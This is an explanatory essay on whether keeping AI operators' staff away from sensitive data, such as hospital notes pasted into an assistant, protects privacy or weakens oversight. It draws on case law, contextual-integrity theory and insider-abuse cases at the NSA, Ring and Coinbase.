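# When keeping people away from sensitive data makes AI safer, and when it weakens oversight

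## What does it mean to keep people out of the data?

Machine-only access means that software may process certain data, but no employee of the operator, the organisation that runs the software, can read that data in normal operation. The operator may be an AI developer, a cloud provider or a public body. Its staff still write the programs and maintain the machines. The arrangement is usually meant to protect against insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems or data, including contractors. Insiders might snoop, steal or take a bribe. The usual worry is that the arrangement also shuts out people who sometimes catch the software's mistakes.

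This question became pressing for AI companies in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts two companies' approaches. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began requiring that business customers' conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it could police its customers' conversations without storing them. Both companies gave safety as a reason.

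### A hospital and its assistant

Suppose a hospital's doctors and nurses put patient notes into an AI assistant run by an outside company. A doctor pastes in three days of notes on a patient who came in after an overdose and asks for a discharge summary. The notes include the patient's name, the drug, the number of tablets and a few lines about a failing marriage.

The hospital is invented, but the habit is common. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed doctors at the Mayo Clinic during a two-month pilot. Eighteen of 20 respondents used the assistant at the start and 15 of 17 at the end, when use had shifted towards documentation and summaries. Elsewhere, some staff use AI tools that their employers have not approved. In a market-research survey summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’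 in healthcare*, 17% of these users said they sometimes or often included identifiable patient data, and another 27% said they rarely did. One US healthcare organisation blocked an AI tool after finding that a single physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026).

A hospital can also run the model on its own servers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that did so for 1,028 users. No outside company then handles the data, and the insiders to worry about are hospital staff, some of whom may know the patient.

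### The path of a conversation

The doctor's request leaves the hospital encrypted. An encryption key is a secret number that turns scrambled data back into readable text, so anyone who has the key, or can make a machine use it, can read the data. Encrypting the request in transit protects it from eavesdroppers on the network, but not from the company that receives it, which has to decrypt the request to answer it. A contractor may handle the decryption. For some regional traffic, for example, OpenAI relies on Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests within the chosen region.

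The model then works on the readable notes in a server's memory. Nobody needs to see them for this, but an engineer with full control of the server could copy the memory. Secure enclaves (hardware-isolated computing areas) are meant to prevent this. After the model replies, OpenAI's servers may keep the intermediate numbers it computed from the prompt, encrypted and for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating the work.

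What happens next depends on how the data is stored. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes abuse monitoring logs from application state. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated screening, while application state is the data a feature needs to keep working, such as conversation history. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, and it keeps some application state until the customer deletes it. Once the notes are stored, a person could for the first time read them at leisure, and that person need not work for the operator. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns users that their own organisation's administrator may be able to read, export and audit what they type. A nurse who is also a patient at the hospital might mind its IT department reading the notes more than she would mind a distant engineer reading them.

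Screening for misuse happens at the same time. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, such as "self-harm, high severity", usually after learning from labelled examples. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, classifies prompts and responses, then looks for patterns across a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and whether someone keeps trying to get round the safeguards. A second AI model may then re-examine a sample of the flagged material. The overdose notes could easily set off an alert at this point without any person having read them.

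Microsoft brings in a person to confirm or correct the classification when the automated review is not confident enough or is not working. According to Microsoft's account of its data handling, the employee looks up the flagged request by its number from a secured workstation, with a team manager's approval. This means that someone outside the hospital reads about the tablets and the marriage.

A conversation may also become training material. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes reviewers, some of them contractors, who judge whether the consumer assistant's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before it sends them to contractors. That protects the doctor more than the patient, whose name is in the text of the note. Much therefore depends on which account the doctor used. OpenAI's *Business data privacy,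 security, and compliance*, for example, says the company does not train on business or healthcare customers' content by default. Disputes can still arise when there is a contract. Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports a class action alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital let a vendor take recordings of patient conversations offsite to improve its products.

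The last method is deletion, which does not always remove every copy. When a Gemini user deletes a chat that a reviewer has already seen, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years.

### Who might want to look

Four people might ask to see the overdose notes. A support engineer has a complaint from the hospital that the summary left out an allergy, and wants to see the text that produced the error. A misuse reviewer has an alert about lethal doses and must decide whether the request came from a doctor or someone planning a poisoning. A training annotator wants realistic medical conversations to correct, but doesn't need this particular one. An outside auditor wants to know whether the operator keeps its promises, and may care more about who else opened the notes than about what they contain.

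OpenAI says its staff or contractors may read consumer chats for four reasons: abuse and security investigations, support, legal matters, and improving its models (unless the user has opted out). The engineer, the reviewer and the annotator each fit one of these, but the auditor doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

### Degrees of exclusion

An operator can keep such people out more or less firmly. The weakest way is to leave the data where staff can open them and forbid staff to look. Hospitals have long experience of the limits of such rules. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that in the first seven months of 2018, the monitoring system at one large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for opening records of patients they were not treating and had no permission to see, although the rule against doing so was in force throughout.

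Permission controls enforce the rule by opening a record only to certain people or roles, and an access log records who opened what and when. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* explains that a good log lets an administrator find out which patients' records a given user opened and which users opened a given patient's record. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe controls of this kind for consumer chats. At Anthropic, by default, only designated members of a safety team may read a consumer's conversation, and only to enforce the usage policy, unless the user shares it as feedback. The log is useless if nobody examines it, and whoever administers the permissions can often grant themselves access.

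Emergency access goes further, because nobody holds a standing permission. Hospitals call it "breaking the glass". *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a process in which a clinician may override the normal controls in a true emergency, but must give a justification, leaves an automatic log entry and faces a review afterwards. How much this restricts access depends on how rare the emergencies are. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the system's users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. At that rate, the override is routine access with a form to fill in. Microsoft's procedure for misuse reviewers falls between standing permission and emergency access, because the reviewer needs fresh approval each time, but a flagged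 conversation is enough reason to request it.

Another approach is to encrypt the data under keys that the operator lacks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing, which keeps the content on the customer's infrastructure. An option then under development would instead store it on OpenAI's infrastructure under keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related conversations together and send OpenAI a safety signal, a short alert that gives a category and a severity but none of the text. The hospital gets the full alert and can choose to share more. However, "customer-controlled key" can mean only that the customer may withdraw a key that the operator's servers otherwise use freely. Software also has to decrypt the notes somewhere to screen them, so how well this approach keeps people out depends on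 who can get into that machine or change the program that runs on it.

Finally, the operator can choose to store nothing. Under zero data retention, the provider promises not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. The text still exists in memory while the model works on it, and the hospital still has its own copy. Providers also make exceptions. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, even when the customer has zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company may keep flagged conversations too.

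The table shows how these degrees apply to the overdose notes, assuming the hospital has a business contract and has not agreed to let its data be used for training.

| Degree | Support engineer | Misuse reviewer | Training annotator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy against looking | Can read; a rule forbids it | Can read; a rule forbids it | Can read; a rule forbids it | Reads what the operator hands over |
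| Permissions with logs | Reads for a support request, and leaves a log entry | Reads flagged notes, and leaves a log entry | Has no permission | Can check the log; reads notes only with permission |
| Emergency access only | Reads after declaring an emergency | Reads after declaring an emergency | Has no ground for access | Can check each emergency afterwards |
| Keys the operator lacks | Reads what the hospital shares | Sees category and severity | Cannot read | Needs the hospital's consent |
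| No storage | Needs the hospital to send the notes again | May get an alert; reads only under the exceptions | Has nothing to read | Has no notes to check, only software and settings |

The strictest option, zero retention, is not always best for a hospital, which may later need records to account for what happened to a patient's notes. Anthropic directs organisations that handle patient data under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, to an arrangement based on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells them they do not also need zero retention. Under that arrangement, Anthropic may keep data, protected by those safeguards.

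### Access to data and control over decisions

Being able to read the data is separate from being able to change what the system does. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day is based on the experiences of real nurses. Susan reads AI-written summaries of patients' charts and suggests corrections, so she has plenty of access to data. But she is working a shift she had asked not to work, and more access would not have helped, because all week she could find nobody on staff who could override the AI scheduling system.

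A company can also act against a customer whose data its staff have not read. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can use a safety signal to decide whether to take action against a customer whose conversations they cannot read. Microsoft offers some customers with highly confidential data a service without human review, but it may still restrict their access based on automated review. In the example, the operator might suspend the hospital's assistant because of a run of overdose alerts, even though nobody at the company has seen any of the notes.

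Oversight here means the ability of accountable people to find out what a system did, judge it and correct it. They need evidence to find out what it did and control to correct it. A log, a test on invented patients or a copy that the hospital chooses to share might serve as evidence in place of the raw notes. An operator that says "humans remain in charge" may therefore be telling the truth about control even though its staff have very little evidence to base their decisions on.

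### The two claims

One claim is that exclusion reduces abuse by insiders. Somebody who cannot open the overdose notes cannot gossip about them, sell them or hand them over under threat. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technical barriers give stronger guarantees than policy alone and can support safeguards against misuse without routine human access. The case of the 444 hospital employees shows that insider abuse is a real problem, but not that locking out an AI company's staff solves it, because the abuse may move to whoever still has access, such as the hospital's administrators or the engineers who write the screening software.

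The other claim is that keeping people out of the data removes evidence that oversight needs. Microsoft partly agrees, telling customers that without human review its detection of abuse "may be less accurate", though it does not say by how much. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. The lost evidence could also include signs of wrongdoing by the operator. If the company broke its contract and trained a model on the hospital's notes, an annotator who recognised them as patient records might be the only person able to report it.

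Both claims can be true of the same restriction. The engineer who would have read the notes out of curiosity may also be the one who would have noticed the missing allergy, using the same permissions. For each kind of data and each kind of reader, we have to settle how much abuse the restriction prevents, what evidence it removes, and whether anything else can supply that evidence.

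## Is privacy harmed if only a machine reads the data?

Suppose the operator's classifier reads the overdose notes and no employee ever does. If the patient loses no privacy, machine-only access solves the privacy problem, and the only remaining question is how much evidence is lost. If the patient does lose some privacy, the operator could wrong the patient even while keeping its promise that nobody will read the notes. Lawyers and philosophers were debating this long before hospitals had AI assistants, mostly in relation to email and wiretapping.

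### The argument that machine reading is harmless

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, defended the mass collection of personal data for intelligence purposes in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, a December 2005 newspaper article. Computers would first search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers of possible interest, and Posner argued that this processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy". TeachPrivacy, a blog that attacked the article on the day it appeared, quotes Posner's two reasons, which are that a computer is not a sentient being and that its sifting keeps most private data away from intelligence officers.

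The argument about sifting would hold even if computers were sentient, but its strength depends on what sifting is compared with. It leads to fewer people reading the data than if officers went through all of it, but still more than if the government had never collected it.

Bruce Boyden, a law professor, made a more careful case. Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, asked whether scanning email without consent breaks the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the US federal law that protects messages in transit. The argument runs roughly like this:

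1. A loss of privacy requires at least the prospect that a human being will become aware of what a message contains.
2. A computer that scans a message and keeps no record of its contents creates no such prospect.
3. The scan is therefore no privacy harm, and in the Act's terms it does not "intercept" the message.
4. If the scan causes some other harm, some other branch of law should deal with it.

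The legal blog barnoldlaw (2012) reprints much of Boyden's conclusion, including two analogies. In the first, a computer scanning email is like a thermostat, which trips a switch without watching the house. In the second, a server explodes while checking an attachment for malware and destroys the sender's stored mail. The sender has suffered a real loss from a use of the message, but Boyden treats it as negligence or breach of contract rather than a privacy harm. Boyden would likewise leave unfair procedures to the constitutional law of due process.

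The condition that the computer keeps no record matters a great deal. A classifier meets it if it reads the overdose notes in memory, finds nothing and keeps no copy. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs do not meet it, because a person could open them. It is less clear whether an alert does. "Self-harm, high severity" contains none of the text, but it records what the notes were about and is meant for a person to read. Posner set no such condition and applied the argument to collecting data as well as scanning it.

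Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger’s Robot*, calls the harmlessness of machine reading the "received view" and finds that most judges and scholars who have considered the question hold it, though Kerr does not. A US appeals court panel took the same line in *Warshak v. United States*, as *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) recounts: a computer that scans millions of emails for viruses or pornography does not invade anyone's privacy interest in their content. (The full court later vacated that ruling on other grounds.)

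### Gmail

Google launched Gmail in 2004 and paid for it with advertisements that software matched to the text of users' messages. The first question in Gmail's help centre was whether Google was reading users' email. *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?* reproduces the answer posted in March 2006, in which Google pointed out that its computers scanned messages for spam and viruses, as all major webmail services did. Comparing ad matching to this scanning is fair if all that matters is whether a person reads the message.

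One early objection was that a person might still learn something about an email that only software had read. The Register (2004) observed that when a user clicks on an advertisement, one can infer something about the email that prompted it.

The dispute reached a federal court in California, where Google asked Judge Lucy Koh to dismiss a class action under the wiretap laws. In September 2013, Koh let most of the claims proceed. According to EPIC's *Court Rules that Gmail Case Can Go Forward* (2013), Google had argued that scanning Gmail messages was part of its ordinary course of business, and the court answered that an interception must be "instrumental" to providing email, so a general business interest was not enough. Mintz's *Google Must Face Most Claims in Keyword Wiretap Class Action* (2013) adds that Koh also rejected the argument that Gmail users and the people who wrote to them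 had consented. Consumer Watchdog reported Google's response that automated scanning gave users security and spam protection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Gmail Illegal?* argued that Koh was wrong about consent.

Koh's test distinguishes between purposes, regardless of whether the reader is human. The spam filter and the advertising system were both software reading the same messages. But a provider can hardly run a usable email service without a spam filter, while it can do so without profiling its users.

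The litigation never settled whether the scanning did any harm. *Court refuses to certify Gmail class action* (Dissent, 2014) reports that Koh would not let the plaintiffs sue as a group because whether each person had consented was an individual question. A Massachusetts Superior Court judge dismissed a similar complaint in *Deborah L. Marquis vs. Google, Inc* because the state's wiretap law did not cover conduct outside the state. Google announced in 2017 that it would stop scanning Gmail for advertising, though not for other purposes, as Slashdot's *Why Email Providers Scan Your Emails* notes.

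A year later, Sophos News' *Someone else is reading your Gmails* (2018) described how people at outside software developers, and sometimes at those developers' partners, were reading users' messages. Any promise Google had made about its own employees did not cover these outside readers.

### "No human is reading"

The Register warned in 2004 that police and intelligence agencies would adopt the idea that computer analysis is not a search. Governments had already used it. In The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, the philosopher Samir Chopra traces what he calls the "Google defense" to 1995, when email was scanned at Harvard University and a US attorney said that users' privacy was intact because programs had done the scanning. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, offered the same reassurance in 2013.

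Schneier explains in *The Problem With Computer Surveillance* that when the US Department of Defense says it "collects" data, it means that a person looks at the data or analyses it. An agency could therefore store everybody's messages and truthfully say that it had collected almost none of them. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, Schneier describes how the British intelligence agency GCHQ, with the NSA's help, gathered millions of webcam images from Yahoo users who were not suspected of anything. Boyden's argument supports neither practice, since both agencies kept what they gathered.

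David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, came closest to the modern case for machine-only access when, as Grossman reports in *Automate and chill*, he told a London audience in 2013 that "we're safer with computers because they're not conscious". A computer, unlike a human reader, cannot be tempted to pry. Grossman answers that people still choose what the computer searches for, and that those people can be bribed, blackmailed or deceived. Grossman also notes that European data protection law covers automated processing whether or not anybody looks at the data. Omand may well be right that software reduces temptation. That is a reason to prefer software to human readers, but it doesn't settle whether reading the data was acceptable in the first place.

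### What the program is able to do

Chopra and White argue in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* that whether privacy is breached does not depend on whether a person or only a program had access to the data. They think what matters is what the program is "both able and empowered to do" with what it has read. Suppose two programs read the same overdose notes. One can move a message to the spam folder, and the other can pass the patient's name to an insurer. The patient has much more to fear from the second program, even if neither is aware of anything.

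Chopra and White also want the law to treat such a program as the company's agent, much like an employee, so that the company counts as knowing the information the program has obtained. Otherwise, according to Chopra (2012) in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, the company puts up an "automation screen" between itself and its software and disowns the information the software obtains. The proposal is awkward for machine-only access because an operator whose classifier had flagged the overdose might count as knowing about it, with whatever liability follows, although none of its employees knew. Chopra accepts that duties of confidentiality, including medical ones, can limit this kind of attribution.

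Kerr's claim is more modest. A machine can form reliable beliefs about a person and act on them in ways that affect the person's prospects, and Kerr takes this to be enough for a person to have less privacy than before, consciousness or no consciousness. Whether the loss wrongs anybody is a further matter. (People lose privacy to their doctors all the time and are mostly glad of it.)

In *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, Chopra (2014) passes on a friend's compromise, that machine reading is perhaps wrong but less wrong than human reading. We similarly mind a police dog sniffing a bag less than an officer rummaging through it. This seems right about the sniff, but the officer opens the bag when the dog barks, and a person may likewise read the data when a machine flags it.

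The same thought is a problem for Boyden's example of the exploding server. The explosion would have destroyed the stored mail regardless of what it revealed about its owner. In Grossman's examples, by contrast, automated processing puts someone on a no-fly list, ruins a credit score or stops a benefit payment because of what the data seem to show about that person. Boyden could reply that these are failures of fair procedure, and a wiretap law with uniform penalties may indeed be a clumsy way to deal with them. Still, Boyden's argument is more convincing about one American statute than about privacy in general. If software finds the overdose in the notes and the patient loses a job over it, the patient has suffered the harm that medical confidentiality exists to prevent.

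### Do people mind machines less?

Another reply to Posner and Boyden is that being watched changes how people behave, whoever or whatever is watching. Grossman takes this point from Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who argues in an essay that whether watching is an invasion does not depend on the watcher's intelligence. The reply is partly a claim about psychology, and experiments on it have had conflicting results.

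Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people took monitoring by an algorithm worse than monitoring by a person. They ran four experiments:

- In the first, 107 people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had.
- In the second, 157 students invented ideas for a theme park over a video call. They believed that either an AI system (81 students) or a research assistant (76) was watching, and after three minutes the watcher told them that they were not producing enough ideas.
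- The third repeated this with 117 people and tighter controls, such as keeping the watcher in the call for the same length of time in both groups.
- In the fourth, 814 people imagined working in a call centre.

Participants felt less autonomy when an algorithm monitored them in the three experiments that measured autonomy. They also performed worse in the two theme-park experiments, and reported a greater intention to resist in the first and fourth experiments. Telling participants who imagined being call-centre workers that the monitoring was meant to help them develop, not to grade them, reduced the effect.

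Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had found the reverse in five experiments on behaviour tracking at work. People accepted tracking more readily when technology ran it than when humans did, because they worried less about being judged. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the setting explains the difference. When a smart badge gives workers feedback for their own use, they would be embarrassed if another person saw it, whereas workers being evaluated fear that an algorithm will misread them. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Raveendhran and Fast varied the stated purpose of the tracking in one experiment and people still preferred technology.

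Research on customers is also mixed. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes an experiment in which people who trusted machines were more likely to give their credit card number to a computerised travel agent than to a human one. Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli (2023) found that disclosing information to an AI system lowered customers' trust in a brand, especially among those who worried about privacy, and that an assurance of confidentiality made the drop smaller.

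None of the participants were hospital patients, and most of the experiments measured autonomy or trust rather than privacy. Still, the experiments are evidence against any simple rule that people mind machines less, or more, than other people. Participants' reactions seem to have depended a great deal on what they expected to happen with the result.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from expectations of this kind. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information from one party to another. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as health care or education. Privacy therefore does not require secrecy. Patients who tell a doctor about an overdose give up no privacy, because the disclosure fits the norms of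 health care.

Stating a norm fully takes five parameters:

- the **sender**, who passes the information on;
- the **recipient**, who gets it;
- the **subject**, whom it is about;
- the **type** of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
- the **transmission principle**, the condition on which it may pass, such as with consent, in confidence, or under a warrant.

Senders, recipients and subjects are defined by their roles. Malkin (2023) gives the example of a doctor who is also a relative. Different rules apply to what the doctor hears at a family gathering and what the doctor hears at the surgery. If one parameter is missing, the norm is ambiguous. For example, we cannot judge "The hospital shares patient data with a software company" until we know which data it shares and on what condition.

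When a new practice appears, Nissenbaum would first work out its five values and compare them with those of the established norm. If they differ, the new practice is presumed to be a violation, but this presumption can be overturned because many new flows do good. She would then compare the old and new practices in three respects: the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting itself. Whichever practice does better on these grounds should prevail. In health care, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their health and sometimes other people's. The same purposes can also justify overriding a patient's wishes, for instance when public health officials need information to trace an infection. Where a practice has no obvious predecessor, Nissenbaum now thinks an evaluator can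 go straight from the five values to the three-part assessment.

None of the five parameters is about consciousness. Nissenbaum reserves the word "knowledge" for a person's state of mind, so she need not agree with Chopra and White that a program knows things. The theory applies most naturally to a classifier if we treat the operator as the recipient, in whatever role it runs the classifier. The purpose of the reading is harder to fit into the theory. Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need a sixth parameter for use. Malkin would instead handle purpose through roles, so a company that draws on its users' recordings for advertising has taken on the role of an advertiser.

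### The hospital's notes, four ways

Suppose the doctor pastes the notes into the assistant, then emails the finished discharge summary to the patient's family doctor, and a spam filter checks the email on the way. The operator could also run any of three other programs on the notes: an advertising model, a misuse classifier that alerts the operator's safety staff, or a classifier whose alerts can reach the police.

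| Parameter | Spam filter | Advertising model | Misuse classifier | Classifier with police alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hospital doctor | Hospital doctor | Doctor sends the notes; operator sends the alert | Doctor sends the notes; operator sends the alert |
| Recipient | Email provider, as carrier | Operator, as advertiser | Operator, as provider of the assistant; then its safety staff | Operator, as provider of the assistant; then the police |
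| Subject | Patient | Patient, and perhaps the spouse | Patient in the notes; the doctor's account in the alert | Patient in the notes; in the alert, whomever the police think it concerns |
| Type | Discharge summary, reduced to "spam" or "not spam" | Overdose and failing marriage, turned into a marketing category | Clinical notes; then "self-harm, high severity" | Clinical notes; then a suspicion of danger, with details for finding someone |
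| Transmission principle | In confidence, as far as delivery requires | For profit, without the patient's consent | In confidence; then to enforce the rules of use | In confidence; then in an emergency or on legal demand, without the patient's consent |

The spam filter barely changes the established norm that medical letters travel in confidence, through carriers who have no business reading them. If the filter wrongly discards the summary, the patient's care may suffer, but that is not a privacy harm, and Boyden's distinction works well here.

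The advertising model changes the recipient's role and the transmission principle (the terms on which the data is shared), and it does not serve health care. It would violate privacy even if no employee read any of the data.

The misuse classifier involves two flows of information. When it reads the notes, they stay with the company that was already processing them, though the company now also inspects them. When it raises an alert, new information passes to new people. Nissenbaum describes inferred data as higher on a "food chain" than the data it feeds on, and asks whether the norms for the lower data are adequate for the higher. Here they fit poorly, because medical confidentiality governs what the notes say about the patient, while the alert is about possible misuse of a doctor's account, and hospitals have no settled custom for that. Leaving the text out of the alert does not always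 protect the patient either. If a small clinic treated one overdose that afternoon, the category and time might be enough to identify the person.

Whether the alert is acceptable then depends on the three-part assessment. Other people have an interest in stopping a poisoner, but hospitals write about overdoses every day, so an alert from a hospital account is weak evidence of misuse. Changing one parameter, the recipient, could help. In the system that OpenAI previewed, the full alert goes to the hospital, which then decides what else to share. This keeps the clinical detail with people who are already bound to keep it confidential.

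An alert to the police takes information out of health care and into law enforcement. This can be acceptable. Malkin notes that we expect a therapist to keep a patient's confidences unless the patient is in danger. But the therapist knows the patient, while the classifier has a description of an overdose that is already being treated. If patients came to expect such alerts, some would not tell the doctor what they had taken and might get the wrong treatment. An alert to the police therefore needs a much stronger justification than an alert to the hospital, even though the software may have read the same words.

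### Does the theory give definite answers?

These verdicts are easy to reach partly because the example assumes what kind of thing the assistant is. One could compare it to a medical secretary, who reads everything and keeps it confidential, to a dictation machine, or to an outside supplier with its own safety rules. Each comparison implies different norms, and the hospital, the patient and the operator might each prefer a different comparison.

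Legal critics regard this as a serious weakness. People who want web searches kept confidential compare a search engine to a public library. But libraries also ask for proof of identity before they lend books, so a search company could use the same comparison to demand its users' names. The three-part assessment leaves even more room for argument, because it brings in values such as freedom, security and efficiency without ranking them. The critics expect this looseness to favour whichever side can afford better lawyers in court, usually the company.

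They also worry that a company could change its practices so gradually that it never departs far enough from current expectations to provoke a complaint, and the new practice eventually becomes the norm. This could easily happen in hospitals, where some staff already paste identifiable notes into AI tools that their employers have not approved. In ten years, a court might find that patients expect this.

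Nissenbaum partly concedes the point about power. She favours established norms because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise between many interests, but she accepts that critical theorists may call this naive, since norms may simply suit the powerful. She hopes a clear-eyed assessment will expose those cases. Malkin grants that the judgements are subjective and offers the theory as a structured way of thinking. That is a reasonable defence of the theory as a tool for designers, but it doesn't help a judge much.

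Others want to add fixed limits. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a proposal by Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin for a minimum standard of human dignity in every setting. A flow of information that pushed someone below the minimum in one respect, such as the ability to belong to a community, would be unjust even if it improved that person's health. This minimum would block the slow erosion that the critics fear, but it would also make the theory less contextual. The critics do not say that rival theories, such as those based on consent, would do better.

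The theory helps explain public anger. Malkin recalls the discovery that nearly every voice assistant maker was using contractors to listen to some users' recordings. The companies felt free to do this because users had already shared the recordings with them, and the data had technically never left the company. But users had expected a machine, not a contractor, to hear them, and the companies had to apologise and backtrack.

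## How do insiders abuse data access, and what stops them?

Insider abuse means using access granted for work to do something the organisation forbids. It does not include the contractors who listened to voice assistant recordings, because their employers had asked them to. Machine-only access should prevent much insider abuse, but its value depends on how often insiders abuse their access, what they want from it, and how many of them a cheaper control would have stopped.

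### What insiders want

Some insiders are merely curious. In 2013, US Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA how often its staff had deliberately misused its power to intercept communications. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. One employee had looked up his girlfriend's phone number "out of curiosity". A member of the armed forces had searched a foreign country's phone numbers to help him learn the language.

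Jealousy and suspicion were more common. In at least seven of the 12 cases, the target was a current or former partner. One employee found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and collected the number's calls, including those with her husband. Another employee monitored his girlfriend's phone for about a month to find out whether she was involved with local officials.

Insiders also spy on strangers for sexual reasons. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, in 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, Ring let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, open every customer's videos until September 2017. That summer, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, picking out cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A few months later, a male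 employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her. Amazon settled for $5.8 million, according to CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges*.

Money was the motive at Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025, Coinbase (2025) told regulators that an extortionist had apparently paid support staff outside the United States to collect customer data they could see for their jobs. The company refused to pay a $20 million ransom and expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million, according to Fortune (2025). Some of the staff worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm whose agents earned low wages by American standards. TaskUs told Fortune in May 2025 that it had caught two people whom a wider criminal campaign had recruited. In a lawsuit that Fortune described that September, plaintiffs allege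 a much larger scheme, in which one employee in Indore, India, had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone, she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and team leaders and operations managers took part. People who bought the data from the thieves used it to pose as Coinbase employees and trick people into handing over their cryptocurrency.

At Twitter, a government bought private account information from insiders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* announced charges over information passed to Saudi Arabia. That information could help identify and locate Twitter users, according to the department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. Ahmad Abouammo, one of the former employees, went to trial and was sentenced to 42 months in prison.

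Coercion is harder to document, since neither the blackmailer nor the victim has much reason to report it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* calls it under-explored and estimates how many employees might be vulnerable. Across almost 270,000 work computers, about one employee in 500 had opened material that a blackmailer could use, such as extremist content. This figure doesn't measure how many of them were ever approached.

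Different motives for abusing data access require different defences. A jealous husband wants one record and hopes nobody will notice, while a bribed support agent wants thousands of records. A spy may need only a few accounts and may plan to leave the country before anyone checks the log.

### How common is it?

Deliberate misuse by insiders makes up a small share of known data breaches, and the share seems to be shrinking. Verizon, which pools cases from almost a hundred organisations, counts 766 such breaches out of more than 22,000 for the year to October 2025, or between 3% and 4%. The share was 7% in the previous year's report and 8% in the one before. Employees' mistakes caused more than twice as many breaches as deliberate misuse did.

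Convenience was the most common motive for the 766 breaches, at 60%, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33%, espionage and grudges in 4% each, and fun in 2%. If those percentages hold for all 766, a little over 300 of the year's breaches came from insiders with worse motives than convenience.

The CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied insiders since 2001. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on the division's collection of more than 3,000 cases, all of which ended with a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or criminal liability. The collection is better evidence of how insiders operate than of how many there are. Among the stresses that preceded the incidents, losing a job came up 375 times, resigning 245 times and money troubles 33 times.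 Finance and insurance firms were the victims in 28% of the cases classified by industry, public bodies in 20%, and health and social care organisations in 9.5%.

Surveys that CERT helped to run make the problem look much bigger. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) shows that in surveys going back to 2004, between 34% and 55% of organisations reported an insider incident. The surveys and Verizon's report can both be right, because a company that suffers 99 attacks by outsiders and one by an employee is counted in the survey figure, even though insiders carried out only 1% of the attacks on it. The figures also depend on what counts as an insider incident. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) includes attacks by outsiders who have stolen an employee's login. Keeping staff away from the data might stop some of those attacks, but the attacks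 are weak evidence of how trustworthy the staff are.

### Why the counts are too low

These figures leave out abuse that nobody noticed, and insider abuse is easy to miss because it looks like ordinary work. When a woman at Ring reported the colleague who was watching the 81 women, her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. He took the report seriously only after noticing that the man watched nobody but "pretty girls". The FTC alleges that Ring had so little monitoring before February 2019 that it does not know how often its staff abused their access.

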